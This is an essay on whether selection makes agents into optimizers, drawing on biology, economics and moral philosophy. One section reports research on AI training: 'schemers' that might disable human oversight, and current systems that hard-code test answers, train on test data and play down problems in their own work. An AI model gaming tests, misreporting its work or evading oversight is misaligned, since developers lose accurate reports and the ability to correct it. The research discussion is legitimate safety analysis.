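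Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used Swedish records to follow the families of about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 across four generations. Low fertility and high social and economic position each predicted greater social and economic success among descendants in every generation studied. Having few children helped descendants most when the family already had a high position.

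Neither predicted greater reproductive success among the descendants, so later generations did not make up for the smaller number of children. Bolund (2017) notes that the number of children strongly predicted long-term fitness in the Swedish families, and that having many children did not harm the survival, mating success or reproductive success of grandchildren or great-grandchildren. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that the researchers rejected the hypothesis that low fertility is adaptive in the long term.

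That conclusion is strong for these families over this period. It could differ for a population facing famine, where only well-provided children survived, and Bolund contrasts the Swedish result with conflicting findings from other populations. The study was also observational, so couples with many children may have differed from the others in ways that affected later generations. The argument about aims has a further gap, because a couple could want as many descendants as possible and wrongly believe that having two well-educated children was the way to get them.

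In 1990, Tooby and Cosmides offered evidence that bears on this gap. They wrote that the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, had averaged more than ten children per family for years, but that their neighbours showed little interest in how they managed it and did not tend to copy them. If people wanted descendants above all, a group that had so many should have attracted imitators.

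Several dispositions could produce small families without anyone aiming at many descendants or few. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares the proposals. On the adaptive-lag hypothesis, selection never shaped a psychology for choosing the best family size, because a desire for sex was enough until modern contraception separated sex from reproduction. Another hypothesis is that parents try to equip their children with skills, and in modern labour markets further investment almost never stops being worthwhile. Tooby and Cosmides favoured a suggestion by Turke and by Patricia Draper that women judge whether they have the resources to raise a child partly from how many relatives live nearby and can help. A well-paid woman in a city far from her family might then feel less able to raise a child than a woman with little money and a large family around her.

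More recent studies show that the number of children people have still varies systematically with their circumstances and abilities, though not always in the same direction. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* examined Chilean women past childbearing age. They had about 2.7 children on average, ranging from none to 13, and women in higher social positions had fewer. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used test results from 18 cohorts of military conscripts and compared brothers, which removes many differences between families. Men in the lowest-scoring category had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest had 0.14 more.

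Differences like these allow selection on any heritable trait that contributes to them. They are weak evidence of what anyone wanted, since a man may have fewer children because he had trouble finding a partner or a job. They also do not show which traits are adaptations. Symons points out that even if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may have fewer offspring than animals that had no fever because they never fell ill. Similarly, a disposition can be well designed for a task even if the individuals who need it most have few offspring.

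### When competition favours less thought

Selection might make agents good at judging evidence even if it doesn't make them want what it favours, but hermit crabs suggest that stronger competition doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. A crab that outgrows its shell has to find another. If it is alone when it finds one, it can examine the shell carefully, but if another crab is nearby, that crab may take the better shell while the first is still examining.

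Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig simulated this in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*. Each agent held an urn whose average payoff it knew, and could draw samples from another urn whose average it didn't know. The averages ranged from 1 to 4, and samples varied around them, more widely in some versions than in others. After each sample, the agent could keep its own urn, take the other one or draw again, up to 100 times. Its inherited strategy set the probability of each action, based on how many samples it had drawn and how far their average was above or below its own urn's average.

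The agents competed in three settings. Under indirect competition, each agent chose between its own two urns without interference, and rivals mattered only because agents with higher payoffs left more copies. Under direct competition, two agents each held an urn of their own while sampling the same additional urn, and the game ended as soon as either agent chose. Under extreme competition, each agent sampled the other's urn and could seize it, leaving its own for the loser.

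Each population had 1,024 agents. At every update, copies of other agents replaced 1 per cent of them. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and strategies occasionally mutated. Hintze and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 500,000 updates and measured what had evolved.

| Setting | Sampling that evolved | Average payoff | Payoff from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Many samples, and more when samples varied widely | 3.12 | 2.5 |
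| Direct | Fewer samples, adjusted only moderately | 3.01 | 2.5 |
| Extreme | One sample, however widely samples varied | 2.49 | 2.5 |

The rules required every agent to take at least one sample, and under extreme competition the agents evolved to examine as little as they could. Their payoff of 2.49 doesn't show that they chose badly, because a population of identical agents would average 2.5 even if every choice were perfect. Two agents divide two urns between them, so whatever one gains by a swap the other loses. The number of samples is better evidence, as is a second test in which Hintze and colleagues matched the evolved agents against random strategies. Agents from the indirect setting chose far better than their opponents, while those from the extreme setting chose about as badly as theirs.

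Hintze and colleagues stress that the agents in all three settings had evolved the best strategies for their circumstances. An outside observer could correctly describe the hasty agents as maximizing their payoffs, even though they used the least information. The second claim, that survivors behave like optimizers, can therefore hold in a population with hardly any deliberation.

Selection for higher payoffs operated in every setting, including the one that produced careful agents. The settings differed in how much an agent could lose while it was still thinking. A baker who can test a new flour for a month before deciding risks less by taking time to think than one who must bid for the last sacks before a rival does, even if both face the same risk of bankruptcy. Agents in the simulation could not represent their own chances of being copied, so it could not show whether any of them would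 have come to care about those chances.

### Motives that training leaves open

Reinforcement learning, which Karpathy used for his Pong program, makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this need not produce a system that wants high scores, because the reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. His argument resembles the one about sugar. But some AI systems can represent the process that selects them, and later work has paid more attention to systems that know they are in training.

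The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, treats patterns of thought inside an AI system as the variants that undergo selection. Mallen and Shlegeris use it to identify which patterns are most likely, because of the actions they cause in training, to still influence the system once people are using it. *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen wrote in 2026 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the most successful patterns into three families.

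Suppose a system is learning to write software and receives a high score when its program passes a set of tests. One test contains a mistake, so only a program that gives a wrong answer can pass. A fitness-seeker writes the wrong answer because it wants the score, or wants to be the pattern that training keeps. A schemer does so because it wants something in the distant future, such as power, and a low score might lead the developers to change it. A third system has no single goal, but training has given it a bundle of motives that lead it to write the same answer, such as a liking for passed tests and a habit of copying expected answers into the code.

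The developers see the same program and the same score from each of the three systems. If the systems score equally well in training, training cannot favour one over another. Their motives matter once conditions change, as happened with the taste for sugar. A schemer that sees a chance to disable human oversight may take it. A fitness-seeker may do the same if that would secure its score. A bundle of habits tuned to programming tests is less likely to produce a skilled attempt at something so unlike its training.

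Something other than behaviour must then determine which motives arise. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies to every task, because such a goal is reinforced in more situations than a habit suited to one task. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have such a goal. But a schemer must also reason that it should score well only because this serves its distant aim, and if this extra reasoning goes unused during training, it may disappear. This account of training is a conjecture, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

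Even "wanting a high score" covers several motives. A system may want a high reward for the whole task, or it may care only about the rewards that follow its current action, which researchers call the return on that action:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a task has fifty steps and the only reward is 10 points at the end. If *γ* is 1, the return on every action is 10, so a system that aims for reward on the whole task and one that aims for reward only on its current action will behave identically. They could behave differently if developers gave separate rewards along the way. Another kind of fitness-seeker, the influence-seeker, aims to keep shaping what the system does after training and would give up reward to do so.

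Redwood Research describes an experiment that might separate some of these motives. Developers would honestly offer a system full control over its own training and reward inside an isolated computer. A system that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then not release it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because it wants to be released. This experiment does for reward what the lettuce example does for taste buds, though the system may not believe the offer.

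Some evidence suggests that current AI systems attend to how people score them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that they routinely write the expected answers to test cases into their code, train models on test data, and play down problems in their own work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

These are observations of behaviour, so the difficulty about motives applies to them too. A rote habit of copying in expected answers would produce the first item on the list, and *Fitness-Seekers* excludes such habits from the category. If a system found an entirely new way to raise its score, that would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest the system had been looking for one. The evidence so far makes fitness-seeking a serious possibility but does not establish it as the usual motive of such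 systems.

### When an agent adopts the criterion

An agent can aim at what it is selected for only if it has some idea of what that is. People could want many grandchildren long before Darwin, but no one could have wanted to maximize inclusive fitness before biologists worked out the concept in the 1960s. The agents with urns could not have had any idea of what they were selected for. An AI system may learn from its training material that developers score its work, and may work out how they do it.

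Knowing what it is selected for makes no difference to an agent unless it can act on that knowledge. A bird that understood its expected number of descendants would still need to know what to do about a particular berry bush. A software system that understands a test, however, can often raise its score directly by writing whatever the test accepts.

Feedback determines whether aiming at the criterion brings any advantage. If sweetness always goes with nourishment, a creature that wants sweetness does as well as one that calculates its fitness, without the effort. The calculating creature gains only when the cues mislead, and selection can favour it only if they mislead often enough during selection and the creature has time to work out what to do. Reliable contraception has existed for only a few human generations, at about 25 years each, so selection has had little time to respond to it.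 Training can score an AI system on thousands of varied tasks, where a habit that succeeds on one may fail on the next, while the aim of scoring well applies to all of them.

Even together, these conditions make the aim more likely but don't guarantee it. Many people now understand natural selection and could have more children than they do, yet most of them want other things more. Their motives formed before anyone understood natural selection, and learning how those motives arose does not automatically replace them. The descendants Hanson describes, who knowingly value having more descendants, would emerge only after a long period in which people with that value, or one close to it, had more children who kept it.

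Businesses can supply the conditions much faster. The bakers see their takings every evening and can change a price the next morning, so they could learn to run the shop for profit within a year, and people do sometimes come to value a number they at first only watched. But the bakers don't have to aim at profit as long as the shop covers its costs. A chain that promotes branch managers by monthly profit puts more pressure on them to aim at it, because the chain can pass over a manager who cares mainly about bread long before the market could bankrupt the branch.

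## Whether agents should understand their own choices as optimization

The bakers can run their shop without aiming at profit, but someone might still say that they should aim at it, or that they would understand their situation better if they did. Defenders of this third claim need to connect what makes a way of acting persist with what a person should think about while acting. A case from moral philosophy suggests that the two can be very different.

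### A visit to the hospital

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998) retells an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. A friend visits you in hospital, and when you thank her, she replies that it was nothing, since morality obviously required her to come. Most people would find this reply chilling. The friend did the right thing, but you had hoped she came because she is fond of you.

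Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that people should be moved by what they value and value what moves them. He thought modern ethical theories made this match impossible, because people who act for the reasons these theories give lose some of what makes their lives good. A friend who visits only out of duty, or only to increase the world's happiness, misses part of what makes friendship worth having.

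Stocker was writing about moral theories, but selection raises the same difficulty. Suppose the habit of visiting sick friends spread because visitors got more help when they fell ill themselves. If your friend says she came because visitors keep useful allies, she has given a possible explanation of the habit but a poor reason for her visit. That explanation concerns many generations of people, and it can be true even if she came simply because you are ill and she likes you.

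The habit of helping sick friends may have spread because people did not think about its advantages. If friends are most useful when a person has nothing left to offer, someone who first checks whether a sick friend will be able to return the favour will stay away then. People who notice this will trust the friend who doesn't check, so helping out of fondness could spread even if calculated helping would not. This is speculation about the history of friendship.

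Explanations do sometimes change what people have reason to do. Suppose the family at the bakery rests its dough for a day to improve the flavour, then learns that the grandmother only did so because her oven took a day to heat. That gives them a reason to bake a batch each way and compare the two. If nobody can taste a difference, they lose their reason for resting the dough. The history only prompts the comparison, and the family still judges the result by flavour, which it already cared about.

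### Stopping at good enough

Even someone who wants as much as possible of a single thing may do badly by trying to calculate how to get it. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a 1955 paper by the economist Herbert Simon, lists what full optimization requires. The chooser must know the options, attach a value to every possible outcome, rank these values consistently and, if the outcomes are uncertain, know their probabilities. Simon found no evidence that people do this or can do it in choices of any complexity.

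Herbert Simon proposed that people often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, and take the first option they find that leads only to satisfactory outcomes. He later called this satisficing. In one example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, so he may never get to choose between the two.

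The seller could try to work out the best price to hold out for. Suppose he must sell within three days, and each day brings one offer, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day he has to take the offer he gets, which averages $15,000. On the second day he should therefore refuse $12,000, so if he reaches that day he can expect $16,000 on average. On the first day he should therefore accept only $18,000. This plan brings him about $16,667 on average.

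Simon derived the general rule that the seller should set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to the expected value of continuing. To apply it, the seller needs to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. A seller who lacks this knowledge will probably start high, watch what people offer and adjust his price. Simon thought people find this kind of adjustment good enough in many practical situations.

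Chess illustrates how much work satisficing can save. Simon estimated that a mid-game position has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next eight moves by each player. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried. A player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another.

An optimizer could reply that satisficing is just optimization that takes into account the resources used in searching. On this view, a sensible person stops looking when the resources needed for further search would outweigh its likely gain. Simon accepted that we could speak of an optimal amount of persistence if we could measure resources and gains in the same units. But he argued that people generally don't know what resources a search will need, and that finding out would take another search, which would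 also need an unknown amount.

People also often have no common measure for the things they value, such as salary, climate, prestige and pleasant work when choosing between two jobs. A satisficer can set a separate standard for each. The bakers might require a sufficient income, August off and bread they would be happy to serve to friends, without deciding how many euros a day's holiday is worth. Their standards can rise if they meet them easily and fall if they repeatedly miss them.

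Simon distinguished how a person with limited knowledge should choose from how good that way of choosing looks to someone with a more complete model. In a footnote, he added that one could also judge a way of choosing by its survival value. An economist who studies bakeries can do this, but the bakers have only their own knowledge to work with. Simon's argument therefore gives them good reason not to calculate what would maximize their chances of survival. It is less relevant to what they should want, since someone who cares only about money could also satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough.

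### Wanting to win for the sake of the struggle

Games may support the third claim less than they seem to, even though players try to win. In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner who only wanted to get past the finishing line could cut across the grass inside the track. She takes the longer route because there would be no race without it.

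Nguyen distinguishes two motives for playing. Some people play because they value winning, while others adopt the aim of winning because they value the struggle it makes possible. Someone of the second kind may try hard to win a board game, lose narrowly and still consider the evening a success. She thinks like an optimizer while playing, but her reason for playing isn't to win.

In *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, an extract from his 2026 book *The Score*, Nguyen describes learning this from rock climbing. Climbers agree on a difficulty grade for each route, and most treat the hardest grade they can climb as their score. The more Nguyen wanted to reach the next grade, the uglier his climbing became. His friend Sherwood would reach the top of a route, decide he had climbed it badly, and repeat it until the movement felt beautiful. Sherwood's advice to savour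 the movement changed what Nguyen paid attention to.

Nguyen says he could never have discovered the joy of moving well without climbing's grading system, because attempting harder and harder climbs forced him to notice how he moved. Aiming for the top was useful to him because he could set that aim aside. When he decided whether to go climbing at all, he could also consider the road trips and the bonfires.

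The religious scholar James Carse recommended a more open-ended kind of play. Constantin, in *Finite and Infinite Games*, explains that Carse contrasted finite games, which are competitive and come to an end, with infinite games, whose players try to keep things going even if they change into something unfamiliar. An infinite player cares that the play continues, not that she keeps her own share in it. Constantin has reservations about this ideal. Openness to surprise takes energy, and she points out that much of the appeal of finite games is that you get to stop playing when they end. A tired baker might likewise prefer a clear target for the week to constant experiment.

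### Practices and the institutions that pay for them

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described how a person's reasons can change as they learn an activity. In his 1981 book *After Virtue*, an adult offers a child who has no interest in chess some sweets for playing, and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, it has every reason to cheat when it can get away with it. If the child comes to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess calls for, cheating will defeat the child's own purpose in playing.

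MacIntyre called the rewards of playing chess well internal goods, because people can get them only through chess or a similar game. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which people can get in many ways. When one person has more external goods, there is usually less for others, but a player who finds a beautiful new opening enriches chess for everyone who plays it.

The standards of a practice can develop, and people can argue about them. MacIntyre (1980) noted that Homer's list of virtues differs from Aristotle's, and that both differ from ours. To find what the lists have in common, he looked to the qualities people need to achieve the goods of their practices. Honesty, for example, helps apprentice bakers learn because it lets them admit that their bread is worse than their teacher's.

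Practices also need institutions, such as chess clubs, laboratories and hospitals. MacIntyre argued that institutions have to acquire money and hand out power and status, so they always threaten to corrupt the practices that depend on them. In the village, baking is the practice and the shop is the institution that supports it. The family therefore has good reason to watch the accounts, but that doesn't make the accounts the measure of a good loaf.

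### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In a 2026 essay in The Gradient, Grietzer argues that people committed to a practice, an idea he took from MacIntyre, decide what to do by trying to "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing it well, and someone who cares about kindness tries to bring about more kindness by kind means.

Grietzer begins with a puzzle about goals, using the example of two friends having a heart-to-heart talk. If they value the talk only as a means to a closer friendship, it is hard to say when they will enjoy that friendship, since a close friendship largely consists of such talks. If they value the talk only for itself, it becomes a ritual, and it is unclear why they should care whether it brings them closer. Grietzer avoids both answers by comparing a good action within a practice to a note in a melody, which matters both in itself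 and for where it leads.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who listed many qualities of good mathematics, such as elegance, rigour and clear exposition. Tao observed that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others. He thought the best mathematics belongs to a larger story that goes on to produce more good mathematics, and he tentatively conjectured that a single notion of good mathematics underlies all the qualities. Someone who thinks in terms of goals might instead infer that belonging to such a story matters only as a means to more theorems and proofs.

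Grietzer derives from this what he calls the material efficacy condition, which is that doing a thing well must tend to bring about more of it. In mathematics, the actions that best meet the standard of excellence must also, in ordinary circumstances, be roughly the best mathematical actions for producing excellent mathematics in future. He compares only mathematical actions because raising money might do more for the subject than proving a theorem. He also allows for odd exceptions. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics enormously without being excellent mathematics.

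Whether a practice meets the condition depends on facts about the world. In the village, people who grow up with good bread may learn to recognise it, pay for it and apprentice their children to the bakery. Baking well then leads to more good baking. If customers can't tell good bread from bad, or can't afford it, baking well may not have this effect.

Grietzer compares two communities of scientists to argue against promoting mathematics or science by whatever means work best. In one, scientists try to spread what they believe to be true mainly by submitting research to scientific institutions. In the other, they also use propaganda, fraud, threats and bribes. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright to support the view that scientists devoted to maximizing truth would behave like the second community. Grietzer thinks the first community is better at correcting itself, because the practice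 tests each contribution and passes on those that help it flourish. He compares this to natural selection. Scientists who bypass the test rely on their own forecasts of where science ought to go.

Grietzer also doubts that totals such as "overall philosophical excellence" mean much outside a practice. If Aristotle produced some of the finest philosophy ever written, a planner who wanted to maximize philosophical excellence would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of classical Greece. A philosopher can decide what to write next without answering that question.

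### A rule with two limits

Mathematicians can promote mathematics simply by choosing among mathematical actions, but kindness can apply to anything a person does. For qualities like this, Grietzer proposes that the agent give each possible act two scores, one for how kind it is and one for how much kindness it is likely to bring about in the agent's own later actions. Both scores have an upper limit, which is lower for the second, and the agent chooses the act with the highest total.

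Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and the friend who visits you in hospital is choosing among three plans for the afternoon.

| Plan | Kindness now | Later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave slightly early to sign up as a regular hospital visitor | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Stay with you all afternoon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Break her promise to visit, to flatter someone who could give her a job arranging thousands of visits | 2 | 3 | 5 |

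She will give up one point of kindness now for a large gain later, but not six or seven, because later kindness can never add more than 3 points, however much of it she expects. Someone who put no limit on future kindness might count the thousands of visits in full and break the promise.

Grietzer favours the present because we can recognise a kind act here and now with some confidence, whereas someone who sacrifices everything to maximize future kindness may be pursuing something we would not recognise as kindness. He does not explain how to set the two limits, though the result depends heavily on them. If the second limit were 12 and only the job could reach it, breaking the promise would get the higher score, 14.

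The agent in this example chooses the highest total, and Grietzer writes the rule as a sum of two utilities. He accepts that an observer can describe such an agent as maximizing expected utility, and points out that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function. He disagrees with optimizers about the form deliberation should take. The agents he criticizes value outcomes separately from the acts that lead to them, so they would value the thousands of visits almost equally whether or not they had broken a promise to get them. Defending the third claim by saying only that some utility function fits your choices gives you no guidance on how to make them.

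### Whether practices withstand selection

Grietzer also claims that commitments of this kind withstand selection better than goals do. Learning and selection keep changing people and AI systems by strengthening whatever has worked. When a kind act leads to more kindness, its success reinforces kindness. Someone who pursues a goal by any available means instead reinforces those means, which may eventually displace the goal.

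His example is a government that tries to promote democracy by setting up a secret police force to find and kill opponents of democracy. The government increases the force's funding whenever the force convincingly reports finding one. This gives the force a reason to report more opponents, and as it grows it may distort the policy it was supposed to serve. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means does not create this danger.

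This is a plausible account of how some aims go wrong, but Grietzer supports it with arguments and examples, not measurements. He concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves too. Slander may provoke more slander, for example, so a thing isn't good just because it tends to produce more of itself. A reader of The Gradient also questioned whether selection would lead machines to excellences that resemble human virtues, even if machines had their own practices.

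Resisting corruption from within is also different from surviving competition from rivals. The bakers might never compromise on their bread and still lose the shop because they can't afford the rent. Grietzer recognises that every practice needs outside support, such as money, buildings and training. How well agents with good values compete for this support is a separate question.

Even if Grietzer is right about selection, it would be odd for a mathematician to do mathematics *because* the practice withstands selection. She would be like someone who visits a friend in hospital to keep a useful ally. The fact that mathematics has lasted may help explain why there are still mathematicians for her to learn from, but she still needs to find something interesting in the proofs she works on.

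### Optimizers who seldom think about optimizing

Some optimizers would accept most of this, because they never meant that people should calculate constantly. Railton (1984) develops such a position in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He contrasts two devoted husbands. John says he looks after Anne because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Railton thinks Anne could reasonably be hurt by this. Juan says he does things for Linda because he loves her, and that after all they have been through, doing so is almost a part of him.

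Railton argues that a consequentialist, who judges acts by how much good they do, can be like Juan. As *The Alienation Objection* explains, Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading a life that meets the consequentialist standard but doesn't especially care about thinking like a consequentialist.

In one of his examples, a tennis player discovers that his obsession with winning makes him play worse. His coach tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about how he is doing. He does so, plays better and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He can still admit to himself that he wants to win, and he would have abandoned the new approach if his results had worsened. Similarly, a sophisticated hedonist, who wants the happiest life available, can do many things for the sake of friends, but he would not act this way if it were incompatible with leading that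 life.

This is a good answer to the complaint that optimizers must always be calculating. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that it does not solve the problem with friendship, because the problem lies in the conditions under which the consequentialist stays a friend as well as in his motives. Your visitor might come to the hospital because she is fond of you, yet be disposed to drop you as soon as she could do more good elsewhere. You might find this as chilling as the remark about duty.

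Railton had already argued that all commitments have conditions. A person devoted to both a spouse and a child cannot put both first in every conflict, but that doesn't make either devotion false. He added that a sensible hedonist would not keep reassessing his friendships. These points show that a conditional friendship can be real, but Cocking and Oakley are right that the conditions matter. Railton says in a footnote that what a commitment depends on probably matters, as well as how easily it could end.

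The distinction affects what the bakers do. Suppose they could earn an extra €8,000 a year by using dough that needs no rest, though the shop covers its costs either way. A family that would stop resting its dough for a day only to save the shop will keep doing so, while a family committed to the highest profit will switch now, however rarely they think about profit. As Alchian argued, the market requires only that a firm do well enough to stay in business, so it gives the bakers a reason to be like the first family but not like the second.

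Railton also concedes that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of something else they value. This weakens the third claim, because a hedonist would then have reason to stop believing in hedonism. Happiness could remain the standard for judging his life, but he would no longer understand his own choices in terms of it. Similarly, if the bakeries that lasted longest belonged to people who cared about bread and refused to treat survival as their goal, someone who wanted a bakery to last would have reason to become one of those people.

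### What a money pump proves

Another defence of optimization is that anyone who doesn't optimize can be cheated. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of an academic who can choose a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the more prestigious post when pay differs by $500 but the better-paid post when it differs by $1,000, so these preferences are circular.

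Suppose the academic starts as a full professor and a corrupt dean charges $1 for each trade. The academic pays to become an assistant professor on a higher salary, then an associate professor, then a full professor again. After three trades, the academic is back in the original job with $3 less. If the dean can keep offering trades, 300 of them will cost $300.

An academic who knows all the offers in advance can avoid this trap. They can see that the third trade would return them to where they started, at a loss, so they refuse the second. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that works even on someone who knows the offers in advance. The dean first offers the full professorship at once for $1. If the academic refuses, they may take the associate post. If they refuse that too, they can choose freely between the assistant and full professorships.

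The academic reasons backwards from the final choice, where they would take the assistant post over the full professorship. To avoid ending up with the assistant post, they would accept the associate post at the second stage. So the first choice is really between paying $1 for the full professorship and becoming an associate professor. They prefer the first option, so they pay $1 for a post they could have had for free.

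This is a strong argument against circular preferences, but it doesn't show that people should maximize anything. The usual argument for maximization relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An observer can represent someone as maximizing expected utility if and only if that person's preferences satisfy four conditions. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

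In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes a claim that some writers on AI safety use to predict that advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximizers. They say theorems prove that agents who cannot be described as maximizing expected utility risk choosing an option that is worse, by their own standards, than another they could have had. Thornley replies that none of the theorems they cite supports this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about such losses, and other theorems either concern only beliefs or assume completeness from the start.

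Completeness is a strong assumption. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either one. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it, but for many people the dollar would change nothing. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. The bakers may have one between opening a second shop and keeping August free, in which case an extra €100 of profit would not make them prefer the shop.

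A gap creates a risk of loss. Suppose you turn down the egg in order to choose later between the album and the egg minus a dollar. You have no preference between those either, so you might pick the egg minus a dollar, even though you could have had the egg itself. You can avoid this by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down, so here you would take the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects you against every money pump for completeness. If your definite preferences don't run in a circle and you can foresee the offers and your own later choices, the policy also never makes you act against a preference.

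Gustafsson rejects such policies. He holds that the rational choice depends only on what you can still get, so the egg you refused earlier should no longer count. His principle is attractive for someone deciding whether to finish a dull film because they paid for the ticket. It is less convincing here, because you lose nothing by remembering the egg, and remembering it prevents a loss you care about. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* complained that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions need not hold in practice. That is a fair complaint about the title, but it does not refute the argument about completeness.

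Even if Gustafsson were right about all four conditions, the third claim would not follow. Someone can satisfy them without calculating anything. The conditions also don't determine what the person prefers. A family that ranks its August holiday above keeping the shop can have consistent preferences, lose nothing to the dean and still go bankrupt. A baker with circular preferences may stay in business for forty years because nobody ever offers the trades that would exploit them.

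### When somebody else's measure takes over

Accepting the third claim may also have a drawback. People who think of their lives as something to maximize need a quantity, and they can't observe how far their ways of living will persist or spread, so they may settle for a number that somebody else already publishes.

Nguyen calls one such process value capture. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting, usually an institution, that offers a simplified and often numerical version of them. The simplified version then takes over. His examples include restaurants that stop caring about good food and try to maximize their online ratings, and students who care about their grades instead of their education. A pastor told Nguyen that his church had ranked its clergy by monthly baptisms, and that he had come to care less about his congregation's long-term spiritual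 growth and more about giving popular sermons that would raise his rank.

It happened to Nguyen too. He took up philosophy to find out whether life had meaning and whether beauty was real. Then he discovered that two websites ranked philosophy departments and journals by prestige. The rankings had no official authority and summarised the impressions of people he didn't particularly trust, but nearly everyone in the profession knew them. To do well in them, he had to write short, precise articles on technical questions. Over the years he stopped working on the questions he cared about and lost his enjoyment of philosophy.

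He had also wanted a higher score as a climber, but through the grades he found something he loved, and he learned to care about how he moved as well as how high he scored. In his work, he followed the rankings without adapting them to his own interests. He thinks institutional measures rarely match what is valuable, because institutions need data they can collect quickly, on a large scale and in a form that fits a spreadsheet.

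Nguyen's evidence is his own experience and a handful of cases, so it cannot show how often value capture happens. Measures can also correct people who flatter themselves, as when test results show a teacher that a class is learning less than she thought. And not everyone who optimizes adopts an institution's number. Grietzer's rule, for example, gives its highest score to something as hard to measure as kindness. But the risk of value capture is greater for people who believe there must be a score, because a published number can seem to be the one they are looking for.

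The village bakery could go wrong like this without any pressure from the supermarket. Suppose the family starts tracking its online rating and notices that visitors from the city mark it down for its dense, sour rye. They stop baking rye, and the rating rises from 4.3 to 4.6. But the visitors come only once a year, and the villagers who used to buy a rye loaf every Saturday now have one less reason to choose the bakery over the supermarket.

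## Whether competition decides what lasts in the long run

The bakers can turn down an extra €8,000 a year as long as the shop covers its costs. Someone who believes that selection decides everything can reply that they will still lose, only later. A rival that takes the money and reinvests it will grow slightly faster, and even a slight difference in growth eventually gives the rival nearly the whole market. This argument doesn't require strong selection, because weak selection has the same effect if it continues for long enough.

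### Ten thousand years of a small difference

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) noted that the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over three decades. Suppose that two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all it can and grows by 3.00 per cent a year. The other gives up a hundredth of that growth to pay for music, so it grows by 2.97 per cent. After *t* years, the music lovers' share of the total is

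1 / (1 + (1.03/1.0297)^*t*)

After a century they still have 49.3 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would notice. Their share falls to about 43 per cent after 1,000 years, 5 per cent after 10,000, and less than one part in four trillion after 100,000.

Luck slows this down. If each group's growth varies independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the music lovers have about a 37 per cent chance of being the richer group after 1,000 years, and about a 14 per cent chance after 10,000. But the effect of the gap grows in proportion to time, and the effect of luck only in proportion to the square root of time, so a gap that lasts will eventually outweigh luck.

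Growth of 3 per cent a year can't last 10,000 years. It would multiply an economy by about 7 trillion in the first 1,000 years and by about 10¹²⁸ over the full 10,000. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support about 10⁴⁸ economies the size of today's. People may learn to get far more value from matter than they do now, but hardly that much more.

Expanding into space would help less than one might expect, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After *t* years that volume is growing by about 3/*t* a year, which is 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. By then the entire growth rate is no larger than the assumed gap between the two groups.

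The cost of music also need not compound. The music lovers fell behind because they gave up the same fraction of their growth every year, so they spent more on music as they became richer. If they instead spend a fixed sum each year, equal to 0.03 per cent of their starting wealth, their wealth still grows by 2.97 per cent in the first year, but the sum soon becomes a trivial share of it.

| What the slower group gives up | Share after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
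|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points of growth every year | 49.3% | 43% | 5% |
| 0.03 points of growth for the first 1,000 years only | 49.3% | 43% | 43% |
| The same fixed sum every year | 49.8% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

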